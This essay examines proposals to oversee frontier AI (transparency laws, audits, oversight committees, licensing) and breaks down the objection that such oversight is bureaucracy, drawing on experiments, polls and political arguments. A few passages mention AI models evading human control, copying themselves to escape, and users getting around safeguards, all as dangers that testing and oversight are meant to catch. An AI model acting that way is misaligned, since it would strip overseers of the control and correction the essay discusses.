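# Oversight committees for frontier AI and the objection that they are bureaucracy

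## What is proposed, and what the word "bureaucracy" objects to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of the companies' executives have proposed reviewing these models through published safety plans, audits, oversight committees or government licences. A common objection is that this would be bureaucracy. The word covers several complaints, about speed, competence, fairness and usefulness, and an arrangement can deserve one of them without the others.

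### Frontier AI and its developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many different tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting severe cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition says "could" because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it, so a definition limited to models with proven dangers would apply too late. The paper's definition also excludes narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, which more targeted rules can cover.

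A law needs a more precise definition than this. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computation used to train a model, and mentioned 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. California chose the same number for Senate Bill 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the total and places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computation is a crude measure. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) that a developer could train several models just under a threshold and combine their outputs. In any case, only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can pay for the computing needed to reach the frontier.

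### Forms of oversight, from the weakest power to the strongest

The proposals differ most in who decides whether to release a model, what the overseer can see, and whether the overseer can stop a release.

A transparency law such as California's SB 53 leaves every decision to the developer but requires it to publish information. SB 53 makes a large developer write, publish and follow a safety framework, a plan that names the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators (organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) took part. The state receives somewhat more information than the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and large developers must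 send it regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No official can block a model's release. The developer may publish its report on the day of release and may black out trade secrets, but it faces civil penalties if it misleads the public about these risks or breaks its own framework.

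In a third-party audit, someone from outside the company checks whether it follows a standard or its own framework. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to write risk frameworks and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits examine developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An auditor decides only whether the company complies, and sees only what the law or the contract allows. Anderljung and colleagues want auditors to be skilled at drawing out a model's hidden abilities and to have access under near-realistic conditions, with enough money and time, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. An audit, such as a yearly check on practices, can block a model's release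 only where another rule makes passing it a condition.

An oversight committee is a standing group with the duty to review a developer's decisions. It can sit in government or in an expert body, but the committees closest to the work sit inside the company, on or below its board. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, chairs the company's AI ethics board and described it to the US Senate in 2023; Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, gives the full hearing. An internal committee can in principle see everything the company has and stop a release the same day, if the company has given it that power. The company, or its next owner, can also take the power away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this point at the same hearing about OpenAI, which a nonprofit then controlled: "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them."

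A self-regulatory organisation moves oversight out of the individual firm. The industry funds it, and it writes and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American brokers. Its own staff make the decisions, and members must let them inspect their records. If the law makes membership compulsory, expulsion puts a firm out of business, but whether the organisation could also hold back a particular model would depend on its rules. Some designs for AI copy FINRA, and others copy the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

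Licensing, also called approval regulation, is a rule that nobody may train or release a model without an authority's permission. The authority can demand whatever evidence it wants from an applicant, and it can stop a release simply by not answering. Under the milder power that Anderljung and colleagues place just below licensing, a supervisory authority lets companies release models without prior permission and punishes breaches afterwards with publicity, fines or exclusion from the market. A licence can apply to release alone, as with medicines, or to development as well. The argument for including development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally before the public sees them. American law already has requirements that apply at this earlier stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and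 laboratories must register before they handle certain pathogens.

### How licensing entered the debate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he called for government intervention and proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would write, Altman named an agency that could grant and withdraw licences above some level of capability, tests that a model would have to pass (such as whether it can copy itself and escape), and independent audits. He told another senator that he wanted licences for more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, another witness, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration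 (FDA) gives new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both. IBM wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

*Frontier AI Regulation* made the fuller argument the same year. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose involvement bears on the suspicions of capture discussed below. They gave three reasons for regulating these models differently from other software. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Users found, for example, that merely asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks. Second, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Third, models can spread beyond their intended users. Meta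 gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites.

From this they derived three building blocks: a process for setting and updating safety standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Compliance could begin with voluntary certification, move on to a supervisory authority and end in licences. They thought self-regulation was a useful start but probably insufficient. They were also cautious about licensing, which they wrote suits only the highest-risk activities, where weaker approaches look inadequate. Applying it to the systems of 2023 might have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that rules written too early could become hard to change before anyone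 understood the technology.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined legislation for the idea in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, published by Blumenthal's office. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* describes a later bill by the same senators that would also make testing compulsory. Developers would have to submit advanced systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment, and those who refused would face penalties.

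The states adopted the milder forms. Illinois modelled its law on similar bills in California and New York, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Governor Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should have acted first. The federal role in model releases has grown through executive action instead, up to the White House accord of September 2026.

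### Six claims inside one word

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses the word most plainly. Its 2023 paper, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, objects that the Senate proposals would add "yet another federal bureaucracy" and turn audits into a "compliance nightmare". Such phrases cover six separate claims.

Critics also object to delay, both because review holds up useful products and because the rules themselves fall behind. R Street observed that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, and predicted that audits would be "obsolete before they were completed". The lag between a technology and its rules is called the pacing problem. It differs from slow licensing, because a regulator could answer every application within a day and still apply a standard five years out of date.

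Another objection is that the overseers will not understand what they oversee. Blumenthal, who wants an agency, told the witnesses that if it lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go to work for government.

A large company can handle paperwork that a small newcomer cannot. Altman himself warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

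Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the firms it regulates. At the May hearing, Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Four months later he endorsed a proposal for a licensing body with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

One objection is that decisions would be arbitrary, because where no agreed measure of safety exists, they rest on the official's taste or on politics. R Street called algorithmic auditing "inherently subjective", unlike checking a ledger, and feared that each formal sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to say no.

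One objection is futility: the dangerous work will go on elsewhere. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, gives a more detailed version in his Brookings essay *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His agency chased pirate radio stations, and he expected "pirate AI" built on freely downloadable models to escape licensing in the same way.

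Most of these critics wanted some kind of oversight. Booker dismissed a proposed six-month pause in development, but went on to ask for enforceable safety rules. Wheeler called a licence an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment" and in the same essay asked for a new federal agency with enforceable standards. Senator Peter Welch treated the pacing problem as a reason for a standing agency, which he thought Congress should create because it could not keep up with technology itself. R Street, by contrast, rejected both a new agency and compulsory audits, and preferred to fill gaps through existing regulators.

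### Why one verdict will not do

Some of the six claims can be true of an oversight body when others are false. An office that approves every application based on the company's own test results is fast and may well be captured. A panel of eminent scientists that takes two years to review each model is slow, but it is expert and may be entirely honest. A regulator that nobody has captured can still impose costs that weigh most on newcomers, because a compliance department costs much the same whether a firm has fifty customers or fifty million.

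These problems can cause one another. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a regulator without enough expertise has to rely on what the industry tells it, which makes capture more likely. Fixing one problem also often worsens another. Hiring from the companies gives a regulator expertise but raises the risk of capture, while strict conflict-of-interest rules lower that risk but make experts harder to recruit. A fixed computing threshold limits arbitrary decisions by officials, but it also shows developers how to stay below it. California's revenue threshold spares small firms the heaviest duties, though the legislature acknowledged in the same statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

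The six objections also apply with different force to different forms of oversight. All six can apply in full to a licence, but most apply only weakly to SB 53. Nobody waits for permission, so there is no queue, and smaller frontier developers publish a much shorter report. No official decides whether a model is safe, so there is less scope for an ignorant or partial ruling and less to gain from capturing whoever makes it. The futility objection still applies, because the company writes the framework that it must then follow. R Street also doubts that disclosure changes much, pointing to how little food labels affect what shoppers buy. The other objections don't disappear entirely either. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure, too, works only if an agency has the technical skill to know what to ask for and to verify the answers.

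Audits fall in between, because they need no permit office but somebody has to decide what counts as passing. The company usually pays the auditor, so Guha and colleagues fear that audits will become a formality unless government supervises the auditors. Opponents of the Illinois law already complain that it harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). Their complaint is still a prediction, as are nearly all the statements from 2023. The next sections test the six claims against theory, experiments, other regulated industries and the record of AI oversight so far.

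## Surveys, experiments and political speech: why the objection persuades

People may call AI oversight bureaucracy because they have an argument against it, have money at stake, or distrust anything a government runs. One person can have all three reasons, and outsiders can rarely tell them apart. Speeches and essays at least show which arguments people use. Survey experiments can show whether the word "public" or an unwelcome decision changes people's judgement, because researchers vary that one thing and hold the rest constant. Polls show how many people accept a conclusion. This evidence can help explain why people believe the six claims, but it can't show how long a licensing office would take to review a model.

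### Stock arguments against reform

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform have used the same three arguments since the French Revolution. Perversity is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of what it intends. Futility is the claim that it will change nothing, because the natural order of things will reassert itself. Jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger what older liberal reforms have won. Hirschman restated the three arguments soon afterwards in an essay for *The American Prospect*.

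Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay written soon after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, makes a clear perversity argument. It concludes that an agency that licensed only the AI firms it believed safe "will make Americans less safe". Investors would hesitate to back companies that might not get a licence, the essay argues, so fewer companies would work on AI, and the country would lose tools against dangers such as climate change, along with some of its military lead. A few paragraphs later, the essay argues futility: "Bureaucratic understanding will thus always lag behind AI developments." Its reasons, the speed of the field and the salaries that experts command, are reasonable, but they don't show that regulators will always lag.

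President Trump's post of 8 December 2025, which National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025) reproduces, loosely fits Hirschman's category of jeopardy. Trump wrote that America was beating every other country in AI, and that this would not last with "50 States, many of them bad actors, involved in RULES and the APPROVAL PROCESS". The fit is loose because he thought a lead over rivals was in danger, whereas Hirschman's category concerns danger to an older reform. Later that week he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States that kept enforcing them could lose some federal broadband money.

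The post combines two complaints, one about having to follow many states' laws and one about needing approvals. A developer that releases one model nationwide does have to comply with every state's law, and a single national rulebook would remove that burden. But California, which the National Law Review names among the order's targets, has no approval process for frontier models under SB 53.

Trump's post of 14 September 2026 is harder to classify. It said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. This is a view about who should oversee AI, not a prediction that oversight will fail. By June the administration had itself begun to restrict the release of new models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, described the result in Hyperdimensional's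 *What Should Be Done* as licensing in all but name. One could conclude that the president had objected to other people's approval processes, not to approval itself. Ball gives a kinder explanation, which is that most of the officials now making these decisions had not worked on AI a year earlier, and the abilities of the new models forced them to act.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, found a serious argument in the September post. He points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore fire the head of an AI regulator at will. This is a strong objection to a licensing office or a committee of presidential appointees, which might rule on a model according to short-term politics. It is a much weaker objection to third-party audits, which Gadinis recommends,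 and hardly applies to a committee on a company's board.

Hirschman's three arguments leave open whether there was a problem to solve, but some critics of AI oversight also deny that there is one. Ball recalls a draft executive order, leaked in late 2025, that called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". The Law & Liberty essay likewise expresses doubt that a machine would want to dominate anyone. These claims are about AI, so they would count equally against a regulator that was quick, expert and honest. They need an answer, but calling a committee bureaucratic does not strengthen them.

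Recognising a stock argument doesn't refute it. Hirschman told reformers to take all three seriously, because opponents are good at spotting the real dangers in a proposal. He also asked how likely each danger was. His example was a plan, pioneered by Wisconsin, to collect child support by deducting it from absent fathers' wages. A memorandum listed what might go wrong: fathers might take jobs off the books, press for abortions, or move to another state under a new identity. The list was surprisingly long, but Hirschman wrote that picturing such reactions "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence". The same applies to predictions that investors will abandon AI or that developers will work in secret. Some surely would, but estimating how many requires evidence from industries that already have approval rules.

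*Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* criticises Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, arguing that he described conservatism in general and that reaction is something distinct. If so, people who fear that AI licensing will cause unintended harm are expressing an ordinary political attitude, and their fear is not a sign of bad faith.

### Stock arguments for oversight

While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had matching habits of argument, and he added a chapter on them. Reformers warn that disaster is close and that action cannot wait, whatever its consequences. They say that history is on their side. They also insist that good things go together, so their reform conflicts with nothing else of value.

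Ball's essay, which argues for private auditors of AI companies, has traces of the first two. He calls it a legitimate objection that such auditors would only check a company against its own safety framework, and part of his reply is that "we do not have much time". He also says the idea has momentum in the safety community, the companies and Congress. That momentum may help a bill pass, but it isn't evidence that audits work. Ball does give better reasons, chiefly that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the companies are best placed to write a good one.

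The third habit appears among the critics. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* rejects licensing and proposes an expert advisory board, modeled on one that advises the American government on dangerous biological research. According to the article, such a board would avoid excessive caution while giving "swifter access to the substantial benefits of safe A.I." Because the board could only advise, it would delay very little but might also prevent very little, a drawback the article does not discuss.

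Hirschman thought the warning of disaster was the easiest of the three to give up, since a good reform can be defended as right and just. That advice suits child support better than frontier AI, because preventing a catastrophe is the main reason anyone gives for licensing the most capable models, and little of the case would remain without it. His complaint about acting "regardless of the consequences" applies to AI much better, since even a very large danger doesn't show that a particular committee would reduce it. Hirschman also noticed that people who believe their reform has no drawbacks may turn against whatever stands in its way and become willing to sacrifice other things they used to value.

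### Do people mark down whatever is public?

People who already expect governments to bungle find it easier to believe that a reform will backfire (perversity) or achieve nothing (futility). Researchers in public administration have tested whether people judge an organisation more harshly merely because it is public.

Marvel (2016), in *Unconscious Bias in Citizens' Evaluations of Public Sector Performance*, ran three survey experiments about the United States Postal Service. He used implicit association tests, which treat the speed at which a person pairs two ideas as a measure of how strongly the person links them. People's unconscious associations with the public sector lowered their ratings of the postal service, and good news about its performance helped only briefly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A replication of "Unconscious bias in citizens' evaluations of public sector performance"*,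 repeated the work with 1,410 people in China. They found the same bias, but also signs that it could change in a culture that favours the public sector. FORRT's replication database entry, *Unconscious Bias in Citizens' Evaluations of Public Sector Performance*, records the outcome as mixed.

In a simpler design, everybody reads the same description of an organisation and only the label changes. Hvidman and Andersen (2016), in *Perceptions of Public and Private Performance*, asked Danish students to rate a hospital with modern technology and highly professional staff, telling some that it was public and others that it was private. The public label made students think the hospital was less efficient and more burdened with red tape, but not that it cared less about its patients. Denmark seemed an unlikely place to find such a bias, because the state pays for health care there and politicians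 seldom attack civil servants.

The result was not replicated in the United States. In *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs*, Meier, Johnson and An (2019) repeated the hospital experiment twice, once with 554 adults and once with 638 students, including some who read about a nonprofit hospital. They found no penalty for the public label on efficiency, effectiveness, red tape or benevolence. On every dimension, the gap between the public and private labels was about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far people's answers spread) or less. Given the margin of error, there could still be a small bias, but not a large one.

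The null result has some weaknesses. About 43 per cent of the students couldn't say afterwards which kind of hospital they had read about, and the label could not have influenced anyone who missed it. Excluding those students made little difference, however. Answers to the efficiency questions were also only weakly correlated with one another, which matters because efficiency was one of the two dimensions on which the Danish students had shown a bias. Meier, Johnson and An report that the Danish students rated public hospitals lower on effectiveness as well, but according to later summaries that difference was not statistically significant.

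Larger studies suggest why the findings conflict. In *Citizens' Evaluations of the Public Sector*, Hvidman (2019) found that representative samples of Danes judged public providers of home care for the elderly less effective but fairer than private ones. The negative views came mainly from people who already disliked the public sector. In the Netherlands, van den Bekerom, van der Voet and Christensen (2020), in *Are Citizens More Negative About Failing Service Delivery*, randomly varied what 2,623 people were told about a service's owner and performance. People did not generally rate a service lower for being public. When the news was bad, they judged public bodies more harshly than private ones, and most of the difference came from those who preferred private provision. In public transport, however, nearly everyone was harsher on the public operator.

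The bias seems real but inconsistent, and prior politics accounts for much of it. It may also be a reaction to something other than rules and hierarchy. In *Disentangling the perceived performance effects of publicness and bureaucratic structure*, Van den Bekerom and van der Voet (2021) gave 422 Dutch public administration students a description of an invented organisation that helps citizens deal with government. They varied whether it was public or private and, separately, whether its staff followed written procedures under a manager's direction or settled the work among themselves. Being public did not directly lower the students' ratings, and written procedures made public organisations seem fairer and more responsive. This suggests that people can dislike the word "bureaucracy" and still want bureaucracy when they need equal treatment. But public administration students may like procedures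 more than most people do, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

These organisations ran hospitals, buses and nursing homes, whereas an AI regulator would restrict what companies do, and people may feel differently about that. If the pattern carries over, it should affect the six claims unevenly. The Danish students rated public hospitals worse on efficiency and paperwork, so a listener with the same bias would accept the claim of delay too readily. Danes in the home-care study thought public providers fairer, so the same bias would not make a listener more likely to believe that officials decide arbitrarily.

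Clear information also reduces bias. Meier, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Sector Bias and the Credibility of Performance Information*, showed about 1,600 Americans a description of a nursing home. Participants were slightly biased against for-profit homes but not public ones, and most of that bias disappeared once they saw a plain star rating. They trusted ratings from government and nonprofit sources more than ratings from for-profit ones. If an AI company hires a commercial firm to audit its model, the audit may therefore convince fewer people than an identical one by a public body or a nonprofit.

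### When a rule looks like red tape

Scholars usually define red tape as written rules that are more burdensome than necessary. Whether a burden is necessary is a matter of judgement, and that judgement depends partly on whether the outcome favoured the person making it.

In an experiment with 81 people, Kaufmann and Feeney (2014), in *Beyond the rules*, varied how much effort a procedure took and, separately, whether it ended well for the person concerned. The outcome affected perceived red tape as strongly as the effort did, though with so few participants that comparison is rough. Other researchers have also found that outcomes affect perceived red tape. Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2021), in *Being consistent matters*, had Americans judge a summons to federal jury duty. Participants saw less red tape when the decision went their way, and also when officials applied the rules consistently.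 The two together reduced it more than either alone. *Red Tape, Rule Legitimacy, and Public Service Motivation*, which reports a Korean experiment, describes the influence of outcomes as repeatedly demonstrated.

Kaufmann and Tummers (2017), in *The negative effect of red tape on procedural satisfaction*, found that red tape reduced people's satisfaction with a procedure, and more so among conservatives. Explaining the rule does not seem to soften the reaction, judging by the title of a later experiment, *Rationale and process transparency do not reduce perceived red tape*.

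Suppose two companies each wait twenty days for a committee to review a model, and the committee approves one model and rejects the other. Going by the experiments, the rejected company will complain more about red tape and will sincerely believe that its procedure was worse. Developers' complaints are therefore a poor measure of how burdensome oversight is, and so is praise from developers whose models were approved. The dates of application and decision are harder to bias as a measure.

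The finding on consistency supports the critics. In June 2026 Ball complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do before it could release a powerful model widely. Reviewers without a settled standard will probably decide similar cases differently. Companies would probably see such a regime as red tape even if every answer came within a week, and they would have a good case for calling it arbitrary.

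### What Americans tell pollsters

Dislike of government does not seem to sway most Americans on AI rules, since polls in the autumn of 2026 showed majority support for more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation of AI, six points higher than in December 2025, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74 per cent among Democrats, 56 per cent among independents and 61 per cent among Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports a University of Southern California survey with the same overall result and a distrust of large technology companies that crosses party lines.

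Other pollsters named particular arrangements, and the wording deserves attention.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | What people supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | "more regulation" of AI | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University | "independent safety standards" for AI companies | 86% |
| Harris, for a Harvard centre | regulation by a "bipartisan government agency" | 74% of voters |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
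| AP-NORC | government should prioritise keeping AI under human control | about 80% |

The second row comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports the Harris result. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the AP-NORC survey for the organisation that ran it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carries the Associated Press's account.

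Some of the support probably comes from the appeal of the words "independent" and "bipartisan". The AP-NORC survey found little confidence in either party to manage AI, so the three quarters of voters who want an agency may doubt that the parties could run it. They might not accept an agency whose head the president can dismiss. Navigator found that people most trust independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Third-party audits or an expert committee would fit that preference better than a federal licence.

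Polls that find support for more regulation also don't measure what people would give up for it. Someone can want safety standards and still resent a six-month wait for a useful medical model, or might change their mind on hearing that a Chinese company had released one first. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups different arguments, one about China and one about a catastrophe, and then asking them all the same question. Until someone does that, the polls mainly rule out the idea that the bureaucracy objection has won over the public.

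The objection has not clearly persuaded Congress either. According to the National Law Review, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision similar to the part of Trump's December order that used federal money to hold back state AI laws. Some senators may have been defending states' rights more than AI regulation. The objection has been more persuasive to a smaller group, including the president, some of his advisers and writers at free-market think tanks and magazines.

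### Interest, money and truth

AI companies have a financial reason to dislike delay. Ball explains that a frontier model earns back a large part of its training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of review shortens that period. The companies' complaint is therefore self-interested, but it is also plausible because the cost is real.

Companies can also profit from rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing in 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive had proposed it. Reason pointed out that Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The Law & Liberty essay predicts that established firms would lobby a licensing agency to suppress competitors. A large developer might thus oppose a licence because it takes time, or welcome one because it burdens smaller rivals more.

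The AI industry has funded campaigns on both sides. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one light set of national rules in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, told reporters that "venture capitalists" had cooked up the legal theory behind Trump's December order. On those opening sums, opponents of state rules had about five times as much to spend. Support for regulation still rose between December 2025 and October 2026, though nobody can say how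 much it would have risen without the advertising.

Writers have interests too. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the kind of auditing body he recommends. Readers should know this, but it does not make him wrong about audits. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. For example, a paid lobbyist can be right that drug approval takes years.

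A speaker's interest in an issue changes how much anyone can learn from the mere fact that they said something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that licensing would delay most frontier models by more than six months, and an industry group then announces that it would. If the group would say so in 95 cases out of 100 when it is true, and in 90 out of 100 when it is false, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 41 per cent. Now suppose the reader instead hears a supporter of licensing admit that it would cause such a delay. If the supporter would admit this in 60 cases out of 100 when it is true, and in 10 out of 100 when it is false, the estimate should rise to 80 per cent. The estimate rises in both cases, so a claim from an interested source can be weak evidence without being evidence against what it asserts.

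Admissions of this second kind deserve more attention than they usually get. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, warned against premature rules even though they wanted a regulator. Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI plan, has since said that people in and around that administration made a mistake by playing down catastrophic risk.

A lobbyist can mislead people by selecting only some of the true facts, so checking each fact will not catch every distortion. An opponent of licensing can list useful medicines that regulators delayed for years, and a supporter can list harmful ones that regulators kept off the market. Both lists may be accurate, but measuring the overall effect of approval requires counting all the applications, including the ordinary ones that neither side would mention in a speech.

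## Theory: why oversight might be slow and do harm

Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have described several ways oversight could hold back a useful model or even make a dangerous one more likely. These theories explain how each harm could arise and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. That depends largely on a few measurable quantities, such as how long a review takes and how far a company is ahead of its rivals.

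### Models change faster than rules

Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes's description of the pacing problem: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

American lawmaking fits that description. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley outlined a licensing law in September 2023. In June 2026, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the federal bill he thought most promising was still an "imperfect discussion draft". Agencies are slow too. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 rules on health, safety, the environment and finance. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Workplace safety standards took more than seven years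 on average between 1981 and 2010, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The campaign group Public Citizen calculated a lower average of 2.4 years for economically significant federal rules, but 3.8 years for those completed in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*.

AI models turn over much faster than agencies write rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of language models' abilities, for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, found in July 2026 that no model since had led for much more than three months. The lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, if an agency took four years to write a rule, about thirty models would take the lead in that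 time.

An agency does not need a new rule for every model, though. A duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons applies to the first model and the thirtieth, but a rule that prescribes one particular test may be useless by then. Lawyers often recommend "technology-neutral" drafting for this reason. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses warned in 2007 that neutral wording may suit the technologies of its day but not later ones, and she wanted a legal system that keeps adapting.

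Much of the slowness comes from choices by legislators and courts. Experts and officials told GAO that workplace standards took so long because of added procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of judicial review. Environmental officials said that a legal duty to review certain air standards regularly helped them. Mine safety officials credited their inspectors, who visit every mine at least twice a year, and a dedicated research group. These are the officials' own accounts, but they suggest that an agency would work faster if it were better staffed and had a duty to update its rules. Emergency powers alone may not be enough. The workplace safety agency can issue temporary standards for urgent hazards, but GAO reported in 2012 that it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. It next used the power in 2021, during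 the COVID-19 pandemic.

The pacing problem is worst for a licensing office, which needs a standard before it can sensibly approve anything. An auditor who checks a company against the company's own safety framework can start as soon as the framework exists, and a committee inside the company can change its tests within a day.

### What a month of review costs

Even an up-to-date office takes time to decide, and the delay is expensive because, as Ball points out, a model has only a short time to earn its return. Suppose a model earns most of its return during four months (120 days) at the frontier. That length is plausible because *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If revenue arrives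 evenly over the four months, a 30-day review costs the developer a quarter of that return, and a 90-day review costs three quarters. A 120-day review leaves the model with no lead when it reaches the market.

The loss shrinks if the review overlaps with work the company would have done anyway. If 20 of the 30 days coincide with the company's own safety testing, the review adds only 10 days, about 8 per cent of the period.

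The example also assumes that the lead ends on a fixed date. It does if the rival catching up needs no permission, which would be true of a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If the rival also has to wait 30 days, the whole earning period moves back by a month and stays about as long. The company then gets its money later, and the public loses a month's use of the model, but the company does not lose the quarter of its revenue. How much a licence costs American developers therefore depends heavily on how many of their competitors it covers.

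Ball also described a larger harm. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion to serve a hundred approved customers. That is an argument against open-ended restrictions on who may use a model. A review with a fixed end would not deter that investment.

Only an overseer that can hold back a release, meaning a licensing office or a committee with a veto, does this harm. For these overseers, the argument supports fixed deadlines and early access to the model, so that most of the review is over before the company is ready to launch.

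### What an overseer cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them use that knowledge without anyone collecting it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reflects a similar distrust of central direction and favors durable, general laws over rules written for one technology. It cites Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who called for "regulatory humility" and credited the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment. An official deciding whether to release a model would have to weigh uses that nobody has thought of yet.

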